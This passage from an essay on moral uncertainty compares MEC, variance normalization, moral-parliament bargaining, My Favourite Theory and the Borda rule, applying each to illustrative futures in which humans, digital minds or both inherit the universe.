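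Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that unbounded views should have more at stake than bounded ones in the choice between extinction and the best future. In their comparison, the view bounded only above has the largest downside. Its spread is so wide that, once variances are equal, its good futures barely register, which leaves the unbounded view more influence over how to weigh them. Among the six worlds, the largest downside also shrinks the upside, but when succession is valuable, that downside belongs to the impartial view. The gap from extinction to its best world is 1.46 standard deviations, compared with 2.35 for the loyalist view, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion doesn't carry over to the six worlds as valued here.

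They also object to any scaling that fixes the distance between two extreme outcomes, whether extinction and the best future, the worst future and extinction, or the worst and the best. These distances depend on how much of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that this was over a billion times more than they had thought. Anyone using one of these scalings would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight by a factor of more than a billion in any choice whose effects were already known, such as whether to save a particular city. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, since learning that the universe is large is no reason to ignore the views on which its size matters most.

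The objection also counts against the 62% threshold. Nearly all of the spread in the impartial values comes from worlds that use every available resource, so a larger universe would increase the standard deviation in proportion. The six worlds would keep their order, because the worlds at the top and bottom of the impartial ranking would grow too. But if we added a future in which conscious AIs fill only one planet, its impartial value divided by the standard deviation would shrink towards zero as astronomers discovered more galaxies. The broad version avoids this, because such discoveries don't change a fundamental prior.

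A fixed prior may still leave the impartial view with little influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone who knew nothing about the actual universe would have to allow for universes in which people could create vastly more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. An unbounded view would have most of its stakes in those universes. If the method fixes the view's total influence, very little may be left for a universe as small as ours, and valuable succession would fall in the ranking. MacAskill and colleagues point out that an unbounded view can have a finite variance, but only if extreme values become improbable fast enough. Otherwise, the method can't divide by the standard deviation and gives no ranking.

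## Bargaining between the views in a moral parliament

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Unlike MEC, it doesn't need a common scale for the two views, whether from variance normalization or another source. Someone unsure about valuable succession would ask what deal the impartial and loyalist delegates would strike.

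### Delegates and the pretended lottery

Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and sketched it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009). He presented it as a metaphor that he and Ord thought was roughly right. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians could trade their influence on those issues for more influence on the one they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but still donate part of her income to research on existential risks.

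Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the metaphor of a moral parliament into a proposal. If the option with the most votes won, 51 loyalists out of 100 delegates could choose the humans-only world and ignore the other 49. They prefer proportional chances voting, in which the delegates negotiate, each casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

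This rule gives a majority reason to bargain with a minority. If the 49 impartial delegates vote for valuable succession, it has a 49% chance of winning. The loyalists value that outcome at 0, so they can expect 51 points from voting for the humans-only world, while the shared world would give them 90. The impartial delegates can expect about 49 points from the vote and 99.9 from the shared world. Both groups therefore do better if they agree before the vote to support the shared world.

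If a lottery really decided the outcome, an option with hardly any support would sometimes win. Bostrom, Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but this works with imaginary delegates because they know only what we stipulate.

Newberry and Ord try the model on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a form of utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts other vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. The pie is best according to her most probable theory, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. But 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly oppose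 the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think the curry would probably win, though they can't be sure because they don't specify how the delegates bargain.

### The rules in Rethink Priorities' tool

The same parliament can reach very different decisions under different rules. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a tool that lets people test this, announced in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024). Users fill a parliament with delegates for various worldviews, then pick a rule for dividing money among 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each worldview has scores for which creatures matter, how much future individuals count, whether preventing harm matters more than doing good, what kinds of value there are, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool combines these scores with each project's effects to calculate how strongly each worldview supports that project.

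A supplement, Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, explains the rules.

| Rule | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the highest credence |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Picks the highest average support, weighted by credence |
| Maximin | Picks the option whose lowest score on any worldview is highest |
| Approval voting | Picks the option that most delegates find good enough |
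| Ranked choice voting | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes |
| Borda voting | Compares how many options each one beats and loses to on each worldview |
| Moral Marketplace | Gives each worldview a share of the budget to spend as it likes |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and looks for deals that benefit every worldview |

By default, delegates in the tool approve of anything that gives them at least 80% of what their ideal allocation would. If the same cutoff is applied to the six worlds, the shared world is the only one that every delegate would approve of, so it would win an approval vote however the person divided her credence between the two views.

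Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Based on a 2019 survey, it gave utilitarians of various kinds two thirds of the seats. My Favorite Theory favoured projects against global catastrophes, ranked choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and MEC split the money between shrimp and AI. Approval voting, Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money much more widely. The worldviews and their credences were the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the rules.

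### Turning the bargain into a calculation

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) supply a formula for the deal, which Newberry and Ord leave out. They treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation instead of as voters, and apply the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution.

The calculation starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. An option is eligible only if it leaves no party worse off than that. For each eligible option, we take each view's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of that view's credence, and multiply the results. With *p* as the credence in the impartial view, *I* and *L* as the impartial and loyalist values, and *d* as the disagreement point, the Nash product of an option *A* is:

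(*I*(*A*) − *I*(*d*))<sup>*p*</sup> × (*L*(*A*) − *L*(*d*))<sup>1−*p*</sup>

The parties agree on the option with the highest product of their gains. Multiplying the gains favours deals that benefit both sides. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example in which two equal parties choose between a deal that gives each a gain of 4 and one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the parties choose the even one because 4 × 4 is 16 and 2 × 6 is only 12.

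Rescaling a view's values doesn't change which option wins. Multiplying all the impartial values by 1,000 multiplies every gain on that view by 1,000 and every option's product by 1,000<sup>*p*</sup>, so the same option still has the highest product. Adding a constant to the values has no effect either, because it cancels when we subtract the disagreement point. The multiplier *a*, which could move valuable succession from first to fourth under MEC, therefore doesn't affect the bargaining result.

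Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. Giving all her money to fertility is worth 10 on the first view and −10 on the second, and contraception is the reverse. The bed nets are worth 3 on both. Without an agreement, each view would direct half the money to its preferred programme, which would be worth 0 on both views, so they agree on the bed nets. Multiplying one view's values by ten makes the product of the two views' values ten times as large for every option, so the bed nets still have the largest product.

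Raising the value of a single option can change the outcome of Nash bargaining. In Rethink Priorities' tool, increasing the scale of a project that warns the public about existential threats tenfold was enough for Nash bargaining to favour it. The increase improved the project's standing against the others on many worldviews, whereas rescaling a view changes none of its comparisons between options.

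It is harder to choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the views fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the views bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed. One candidate is the anti-utopia point, at which every view gets its lowest value among the available options. Another is the random dictator point, at which each view gets its favourite option with a chance equal to its credence. A third is something outside the list of available options, such as doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would accept whichever gives a satisfactory theory.

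### The bargain over the six worlds

The random dictator point resembles proportional chances voting. For the six worlds, it is a lottery with a probability of *p* for valuable succession and 1 − *p* for the humans-only world. Its value is 0.1 + 99.9*p* on the impartial view and 100 × (1 − *p*) on the loyalist view. As in earlier sections, the values for the worlds are illustrative, and these calculations do not appear in the works discussed.

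On both views, the shared world is better than this lottery when credence in the impartial view is between 10% and 99.9%. Below 10%, the loyalists expect more than 90 points from the lottery and would refuse the shared world. Above 99.9%, the impartial delegates are so likely to get valuable succession that they would not give up even a thousandth of the resources. At 50%, the lottery is worth about 50 points on each view, and the bargain is the shared world, which adds about 50 points for the impartial delegates and 40 for the loyalists.

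Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the parties to agree on a lottery between options, which lets the terms shift gradually with credence.

| Credence in the impartial view | Impartial value of disagreement | Loyalist value of disagreement | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 | 95 | Humans only 93%, shared world 7% |
| 20% | 20.1 | 80 | Humans only 44%, shared world 56% |
| 50% | 50.05 | 50 | Shared world |
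| 90% | 90.0 | 10 | Shared world |
| 98% | 98.0 | 2 | Valuable succession 58%, shared world 42% |

Bargaining leads to the shared world with certainty when the delegate share is between about 28% and 97%. Outside that range, the side with most of the delegates also gets some chance of its favourite world.

If the shared world is unavailable, no other world or lottery is better than the disagreement lottery on both views. Modest human survival, for example, gives the loyalists 40 points but the impartial delegates almost none. The delegates therefore fall back on the disagreement lottery, in which the probability of valuable succession equals the credence in the impartial view. Someone with 30% credence in that view would accept a 30% chance that humanity disappears.

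At equal credence, taking the humans-only world off the list raises the chance of valuable succession from 0 to 50%, even though the humans-only world had no chance of winning. The loyalists can no longer hold out for that world, and their favourite is now the shared world. The disagreement point therefore becomes an even lottery between the shared world and valuable succession, and the impartial delegates have no reason to give up their 50% chance of valuable succession. Nash's solution satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if the disagreement point stays the same when the list changes, and here the disagreement point changes.

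The anti-utopia point raises a different problem. Suppose the delegates can agree only on valuable succession or the humans-only world, and will get suffering succession if they fail to agree. A strict loyalist thinks suffering succession is no worse than valuable succession, so she has less to fear from failure and a stronger bargaining position. With 50% credence in the view that favors valuable succession, the humans-only world wins outright. With 75%, valuable succession still has only about a 50% chance. Rethink Priorities asks whether worldviews should be able to extort concessions from one another, as a loyalist would if she threatened a universe of suffering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding such threats by ignoring any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the rest when finding each view's lowest value. This rule removes suffering succession,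 and the two-world case then gives the same result as the random dictator lottery.

### How far the model avoids fanaticism

Rescaling a view's values doesn't affect the bargain, so a view can't dominate just because it assigns enormous values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this kind of dominance with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, so even her tiny credence that they can suffer leads her to spend nearly all her time and money on a cause she thinks is probably worthless. Under Nash bargaining, a theory with so little credence usually has very little influence on the outcome.

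There are exceptions, and they depend on the disagreement point. Suppose two theories are choosing between option 1, the favourite of the more probable theory, and option 2, the favourite of the improbable one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that option 2 wins outright if the improbable theory's credence, divided by the other's, is greater than the product of two ratios:

- what the probable theory loses by accepting option 2 instead of option 1, divided by what it gains from option 2 over disagreement
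- what the improbable theory gains from option 2 over disagreement, divided by what it gains from option 2 over option 1.

A theory with little credence can therefore prevail if failure would be a disaster for its opponent and only slightly worse for itself.

For the six worlds, this condition protects humanity better than it protects AIs. No world on the list is worse than valuable succession on the strict loyalist view, so the loyalists never gain by accepting it, and the first ratio is infinite. If the impartial view is improbable, its delegates can't force valuable succession on the loyalists, however many happy AIs that world would contain. The loyalists, however, could force the humans-only world on the impartial delegates even when the loyalist view is improbable. If suffering succession is the disagreement point and is worth −10,000 on the impartial view instead of −100, the humans-only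 world beats valuable succession outright once credence in the loyalist view reaches about 1%. If the shared world were available, the delegates would settle on that instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not say whether avoiding fanaticism counts in the model's favour, since they are unsure that fanaticism is a mistake. In their draft, they tentatively rank bargaining below at least one version of MEC. A later working paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023), finds bargaining "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism but still leans towards MEC. In the journal version, they consider it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than MEC with a structural method of comparison, such as variance normalization.

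### Coin tosses and compromises

One reason for their doubts is that Nash bargaining treats some lotteries as compromises. They describe James, who wants to divide a donation between a charity for poor people and one for animals because he is unsure how to weigh the two. If each view's value rises in direct proportion to the money its charity gets, Nash bargaining recommends dividing the money in line with his credences. But it rates tossing a coin weighted by those credences and giving everything to one charity equally highly, because the expected values are the same. Most people who want to split a donation would not be equally happy with the coin toss. In the case of valuable succession, a lottery with a 50% chance of losing humanity seems even less like a compromise with the loyalists.

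Newberry and Ord have a stronger kind of compromise in mind. If two options are each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, they think an option that is fairly good on both would be more appropriate. Suppose each extreme is worth 100 on one view and 0 on the other. They would allow a parliament to choose a middle option worth 45 on both. That option could never rank first under MEC, whatever the unit. It could not rank first in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model either, because an even lottery between the extremes is worth 50 on each view. The delegates would prefer the middle option only if they disliked leaving the matter to chance, and the formula doesn't represent that dislike.

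The result can also depend on which decisions the delegates take together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts against human extinction. The utilitarian delegates care far more about the donation, and the common-sense delegates care far more about the killing. If she treats the choices separately, then under the model she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, each side concedes the choice it cares less about, so she lets the two people die and funds the efforts against extinction.

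Both views do much better in the combined negotiation, which suggests that Jenny should put every decision she will ever face into a single bargain. Newberry and Ord accept that nobody could work out such a bargain, and advise people to convene the parliament for decisions where it seems intuitively appropriate, such as those with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. MEC does not have this problem as long as the two matters are morally independent on every view.

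### From a choice to a ranking

Newberry and Ord say that a theory of moral uncertainty should rank options by appropriateness. But a moral parliament only selects a winner, and finding where valuable succession ranks requires the order of the other options too.

Ranking the worlds by their Nash products does not help. With suffering succession as the disagreement point, valuable succession gives the loyalists no gain, so its product is 0 and it ties with suffering succession at any credence in the impartial view below 100%. With the random dictator point, most of the worlds are worse than disagreement on at least one view, so they have no product.

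A better method is to have the parliament choose an option, remove it, and choose again from the rest. The rounds below assume 50% credence and use the random dictator lottery as the disagreement point each time.

1. The delegates agree on the shared world, which comes first.
2. They have no compromise left, so valuable succession and the humans-only world each have a 50% chance of coming second.
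3. If the humans-only world came second, the loyalists' favourite is now modest human survival. It and valuable succession each have a 50% chance of coming third.
4. If valuable succession is still on the list, it comes fourth. No humans exist in any of the remaining worlds, so the loyalists are indifferent and the impartial delegates get their way.

Valuable succession therefore has a 50% chance of coming second, a 25% chance of coming third and a 25% chance of coming fourth. At 30% credence in the impartial view, these chances are 30%, 21% and 49%. At 90% credence, they are 90%, 9% and 1%.

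This gives a set of chances for each place rather than a settled order, so two people with the same credences could end up with different rankings. The pretended lottery would fix that, because the option with the most votes always wins, but it would also bring back a sharp threshold at 50%. Valuable succession would come fourth when credence in the impartial view was between 10% and 50%, and second from just above 50% up to 99.9%. Bargaining puts the shared world first across that whole range, but the more probable view then determines the order of the remaining options.

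### Shulman and Bostrom's division

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a case for a shared world in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They consider a future with "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, or giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On a total utilitarian view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, they think it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. They recommend making such a division more likely to hedge against moral error, to respond to moral disagreement, and for practical political reasons.

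The human share in the six-worlds example is ten times as large as in Shulman and Bostrom's division, but the bargain would be much the same. If the loyalists still valued the result at 90, both groups of delegates would prefer their division to the random dictator lottery at any credence in the impartial view from 10% to 99.99%.

A loyalist may reply that 0.01% is far too little for humanity. Someone who was 80% confident in the loyalist view would be giving nearly everything to beings that she thinks probably can't replace us. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a principle that supports this complaint, which is that the share of a person's resources directed by a theory should match her credence in it. The theories' representatives depart from these shares only if everyone gains. At 80% credence in the loyalist view, humans would start with 80% of all resources, and the loyalists would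 have no reason to accept so much less. At equal credence, humans would keep half.

The size of humanity's share therefore depends on whether failure to agree leads to a lottery over the whole future or a division of it. Kaczmarek and colleagues designed their rule for people deciding how to give away their own money, where each theory's share can be spent separately. A lottery seems a better model for deciding who inherits the universe if, without a deal, one side takes everything. If each side could use its own share separately, proportional division would be more natural.

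Another reply concerns how much a small share is worth. Under the random dictator lottery, a loyalist who values the shared world at *v* points will accept it only if credence in the impartial view is above (100 − *v*)%. If she values it at 60 instead of 90, because humans would be a tiny minority with no real control over their future, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The delegates could respond by increasing humanity's share. At equal credence, raising it from 0.1% to 1% improves the bargain if the loyalist value rises from 90 by at least 0.74 points. Raising it to 10% does so only if the loyalist value reaches about 99.9, because the impartial delegates lose almost a point for every percent they give up. Some theories of population ethics imply a best division without any bargaining.

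Shulman and Bostrom worry more about whether any division would last. Once the digital minds exist, a simple utilitarian would transfer humanity's remaining share to them. Ordinary democratic principles could have the same result, since digital minds that reproduce quickly would soon have almost all the votes. An equal basic income might be less than a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will pass that wish on to later generations. They ask whether designing minds for this purpose would be permissible. They point out in support of the idea that we already protect minorities who are expensive to support, among them the elderly, the white rhinos and the British royal family.

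### Dividing near and distant space

The two sides could also divide the universe by location. Humans might keep the Solar System and perhaps the rest of our galaxy, while AIs settled everything beyond. On the impartial view, a happy AI is worth as much in a distant galaxy as in this one, but many loyalists would care most about the places where human history has happened.

This trade is like Jenny's. Suppose near space contains a thousandth of all resources, and the loyalists get 90 points if humans control near space and another 10 if humans control distant space. If the delegates tossed a coin for each region separately, both sides would expect about 50 points. If they negotiated over both regions together, they would agree on the shared world, with the impartial delegates taking distant space and getting 99.9 points, and the loyalists taking near space and getting 90.

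Dividing the universe by location also changes how generous a small share looks. If AIs and humans could eventually reach several billion galaxies, 0.01% of the total would be hundreds of thousands of galaxies. Leaving humanity only the Milky Way would be a much smaller concession, though it might sound larger. A loyalist who wants room for humans to flourish could be content with either, but one who wants humans to make up a substantial part of the universe would reject both.

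A boundary far from Earth might be easier to keep than one within a shared society. Humans and AIs would not have to vote in the same elections or share a budget, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach of one another. But the early period would be dangerous for humans, because AIs would have to set out from near space and use some of its resources. The impartial delegates also have a reason to hurry, since more galaxies become unreachable as the AIs wait. They might agree to leave near space to humans only after the ships had gone, when the loyalists would have little to bargain with.

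## Methods that use only the order of the worlds

The previous methods use numbers, such as the loyalist's 100 for humans only and 90 for shared world, but a real loyalist might hold only that humanity's survival is better than its replacement, without saying by how much. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is like this. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help. MEC, variance normalization and Nash bargaining depend on the sizes of such gaps, so they can't use a view like this as it stands.

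Other methods use only the order of the worlds. From best to worst, the impartial order is valuable succession, shared world, humans only, modest human survival, empty succession and suffering succession. The loyalist order is humans only, shared world, modest human survival, and then the three worlds without humans, tied for last. The calculations with these six worlds are again illustrative and do not come from the works discussed.

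### My Favourite Theory

Under My Favourite Theory, a person should follow whichever view she finds most credible and ignore the rest. Valuable succession then ranks first if her credence in the impartial view is above 50%. Below 50%, it ties for last with empty succession and suffering succession.

The tie is a mistake, because valuable succession is better than suffering succession on the impartial view and no worse on the loyalist view. MacAskill and colleagues describe a more careful version in which the next most credible view breaks ties, so valuable succession ranks fourth.

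The jump at 50% is harder to remove. A tiny shift in credence across that threshold can move valuable succession from fourth to first, while a rise from 51% to 99% doesn't change the ranking. Shared world never comes first, although it is second on both views. Someone with 51% credence in the impartial view would give up humanity's flourishing for a tenth of a point of impartial value.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, explains how a defender can answer the complaint about the tenth of a point. The complaint assumes that the loyalist view has more at stake than the impartial view, but any exchange rate between the two seems arbitrary. Without an exchange rate, we can say only that the two views disagree about whether to choose valuable succession or shared world, and that one view is slightly more credible.

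That defence doesn't justify ignoring everything below a view's top choice. MacAskill and colleagues describe Julia, a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a view that ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an acquittal last. She has 34% in a view that ranks them retrial, acquittal, guilty, and 31% in one that ranks them acquittal, retrial, guilty. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the guilty verdict, although it ranks last on the two views that together hold 65% of her credence. The retrial ranks first or second on every view. Julia can see all this from the rankings, without comparing the stakes on different views.

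The method also depends on how one counts views, as the example of splitting the impartial view in two showed. In an earlier defence, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two views as one only if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with tiny credences in many slightly different views. In their example, a person has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, and the method follows utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it. Loyalists could likewise divide over how much of the universe humanity needs, and 2% credence in the impartial view might then be enough to put valuable succession first.

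Gustafsson answers that if the 98 versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group them, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The critic might instead mean that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead to cycles of choices. His reply works fairly well for loyalists who agree on the main point and differ only in detail, but it does not remove the jump at 50%.

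### The Borda rule

The Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend when every view only ranks the worlds, uses the whole order. On each view, a world's score is the number of worlds below it minus the number above it. The rule then averages each world's scores across the views, weighted by credence. Valuable succession has five worlds below it and none above on the impartial view, so it scores 5. On the loyalist view it has none below and three above, so it scores −3. In the table, *p* is the credence in the impartial view.

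| World | Impartial score | Loyalist score | Weighted score | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Humans only | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4*p* | 3 |
| Valuable succession | 5 | −3 | 8*p* − 3 | 1 |
| Modest human survival | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2*p* | 0 |
| Empty succession | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Suffering succession | −5 | −3 | −3 − 2*p* | −4 |

Valuable succession ranks fourth when credence in the impartial view is below 40%, third from 40% to 67%, second from 67% to 75%, and first above 75%. Humans only ranks first below 50%, and shared world ranks first from 50% to 75%.

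A loyalist might have a less detailed ranking, in which every world with humans is better than every world without them and the worlds within each group are equal. The thresholds for valuable succession are then 50%, 60% and 75%, and shared world ranks first at any credence in the impartial view between 0 and 75%.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule to voting methods that compare options in pairs and look first for one that beats all the others. With two views, such a method would follow the more credible one, so it would bring back the jump at 50%. With more views, raising credence in a view can also make the outcome worse by that view's own standards. The Borda rule avoids this when all the views are ordinal.

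The rule's thresholds against modest human survival and humans only are close to the 39% and 62% from variance normalization, but valuable succession now reaches first place at 75% instead of 99.93%. This is because the rule ignores how much value separates one world from the next. On the impartial view, the step from valuable succession down to shared world loses only 0.1 units of value and the step from shared world down to humans only loses 99.8, but each is worth 2 points. On the loyalist view, shared world scores 6 points more than valuable succession. Valuable succession therefore needs three times as much credence in the impartial view as in the loyalist view to reach first place, or 75% against 25%.

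MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule for cardinal views because it ignores how much better one option is than another. In their example, one view values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 90 and 100. The middle option is nearly the best on both views, but if the two views get equal credence, all three options get the same Borda score.

The scores also depend on which worlds are on the list. If we leave out suffering succession, the thresholds fall to 33%, 64% and 71%. Listing the same option twice can also change the result. In a trolley case from MacAskill and colleagues, flicking a switch is the most appropriate option, but if we count flicking it left and right as separate options, doing nothing becomes the most appropriate. Giving each option a size solves this problem, as it does for variance normalization.

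### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson defends My Favourite Theory against the charge that it ignores stakes, but rejects it because, over a series of choices, it can require a plan that is worse than some alternative on every view a person takes seriously. The Borda rule, variance normalization and range scaling have the same problem when applied only to the options available at the time.

His argument uses two unnamed theories, but it works for the six worlds too. Suppose someone with equal credence in the impartial and loyalist views is about to read a new argument for one of them. She doesn't know which view it supports, but she knows it will raise her credence in that view to 60%. A coin toss will then decide whether she must choose between valuable succession and shared world or between humans only and shared world.

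When there are only two options, all these methods choose the one that the more credible view ranks higher. If the argument favours the impartial view, she will choose valuable succession over shared world, and shared world over humans only. If it favours the loyalist view, she will make the opposite choice in both cases. She could instead choose shared world whatever happens.

We can work out the expected value of each plan assuming that a given view is true. The new argument has a 60% chance of favouring the true view, whether that is the impartial or the loyalist one.

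| Plan | Expected impartial value | Expected loyalist value |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the more credible view | 80 | 75 |
| Always choose shared world | 99.9 | 90 |

Always choosing the shared world is better on both views, so she can know it has the higher expected value without knowing which view is true. The objection doesn't require comparing values across views, since each column uses only one view's values. A defender of My Favourite Theory therefore can't dismiss it as he dismissed the complaint about stakes.

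She could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then ignore the new moral argument when it arrives, and he sees no reason why her credences at one moment should govern every later choice. Hänni and Popper (2023) argue in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that following whichever theory is the current favourite can turn out worse, on every theory's view, than another plan, because the theories would have gained by trading influence over different decisions. Following one theory for all time never has this result.

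The Borda rule and variance normalization could instead use a wider list of options. If the person scored all six worlds by the Borda rule even when only two were available, she would no longer follow the dominated plan. Gustafsson replies that her choice would then depend on worlds she can no longer bring about. If the list includes every possible option, Borda scores can also become infinity minus infinity. The broad version of variance normalization avoids infinities by using a fundamental prior, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on a prior she used to have.

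In reply to an earlier argument by Gustafsson about sequences, MacAskill and colleagues say that whether people should look ahead and choose the best sequence is a separate question from how to weigh moral views. But a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to guide choices, and the person in the example can foresee exactly where her method will lead. MacAskill and colleagues explain how one might combine the method with a rule about planning, but they don't show that the method's own advice is acceptable.

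The objection doesn't apply to MEC as long as the exchange rate between views stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. Hänni and Popper explain why with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a person's preferences and those of each view satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and she goes along with the views whenever they all agree, then she must be maximizing a weighted sum of the views' values with fixed weights. Gustafsson concludes that MEC may still be the best approach, despite its arbitrariness. This is limited help for valuable succession, because a fixed rate would keep a person's choices consistent, but she would still have to choose the rate, and the ranking depends on it.

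Gustafsson also assumes that every view has an interval scale. A loyalist who only ranks the worlds can't say that getting the shared world for certain is better than a gamble between humans only and valuable succession. The loyalist column in the table would then be empty, so we couldn't show that the plan was worse on both views. His objection is strongest against people who use only the order even though their views contain more information.

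### An ordinal loyalist view and a cardinal impartial view

Someone unsure about valuable succession may well give some credence to both a loyalist view that only ranks the worlds and an impartial view that gives exact amounts of well-being. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and compares three ways of dealing with it.

One option is to add structure to the ordinal view by turning the loyalist order into Borda scores and rescaling them to have the same variance as the original impartial values. Valuable succession would then rank above modest human survival once credence in the impartial view passes 46%, above humans only at 63%, and above shared world at 99.92%. It would again need near-certainty in the impartial view to rank first, because that view values shared world only slightly less than valuable succession. The 75% threshold therefore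 applies only to someone whose impartial view is also just ordinal.

Tarsney objects that the added numbers are made up. Borda scores place "humans only" as far above "shared world" as "shared world" is above "modest human survival", but the loyalist never specified that spacing. Rescaling by variance also has the odd effect of giving a view more influence over the choice between good options when it treats a vast number of hopeless options as tied. But the invented spacing has little effect on which of the six worlds ranks first. The gap between "valuable succession" and "shared world" is so small on the impartial view that the threshold would stay above 99% even if the loyalist gap between them were a tenth as large.

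We could also ignore the sizes of the gaps in the cardinal view and decide by a credence-weighted vote on order alone. Tarsney gives the example of Alice, who has 49% credence in a view on which option A is better by 1 unit, 49% in a closely related view on which option B is better by 100 of the same units, and 2% in an ordinal view that ranks A higher. A wins the vote 51 to 49, despite the much larger stake in favour of B. Tarsney also shows that ignoring the sizes of gaps can make a series of choices worse on every view, even if the person's credences never change. With three equally credible views, always following the majority can produce a total value of 2 on each view when the opposite choices would have produced 10 on each.

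Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine cardinal views before voting on order. Alice would average her two comparable views, and together they would outvote the third. This would help someone who divides her credence among several impartial views with a common unit. But with one impartial view and one loyalist view, there is nothing to combine, and a majority vote would bring back the jump at 50%.

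Another drawback of the approach is that an option can win because someone loses confidence in a view that favours it. Suppose a person has 4/9 credence in an ordinal view that ranks A, B and C from best to worst, 2/9 in a cardinal view that values them at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in another that values them at 0, 10 and 20. Together, the cardinal views favour C and have 5/9 of her credence, so C wins. If she gives up the view that values A at 20, the ordinal view's share rises to 4/7 and A wins. Tarsney replies that the other approaches produce similar reversals once people are unsure about facts as well as values, so the reversals are not a reason to prefer those approaches.

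## How other moral views change the ranking

With only the impartial and loyalist views, valuable succession has ranked anywhere from first to fourth, apart from a tie for last under the simple form of My Favourite Theory. It has never ranked strictly below empty succession or suffering succession, because neither view ranks it below them. A third view can change that. The limits described here follow from agreement between views and, like the calculations with the six worlds, are illustrative and do not come from the works discussed.

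### What agreement rules out

A method respects unanimity if it ranks one world below another only when at least one view does. MEC passes this test because a weighted average can't put one world above another if no view does. Variance normalization and the Borda rule pass it too.

The impartial view ranks valuable succession far above empty succession, and the strict loyalist view ranks them equally. Therefore, no method that respects unanimity can rank valuable succession below empty succession. This holds for any credences and any exchange rate between the views, so even someone who has no idea how confident she is in either view can use the result.

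Similarly, if every view ranked shared world at least as high as valuable succession, valuable succession could at best tie for first place. Shared world clearly ranks higher on the loyalist view. Valuable succession ranks higher on the impartial view, but only by a tenth of a point out of 100, because shared world leaves humans a thousandth of the resources. Its lead is even smaller on the average view, because the few humans in shared world lower average well-being only from 100 to about 99.99.

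Such a small margin could easily disappear. If the AIs were just 0.1% better off with humans around, perhaps because they enjoyed the company, the impartial view would no longer prefer valuable succession. Valuable succession could then at best tie for first place, however credence was divided between the two views.

### Group prioritarianism

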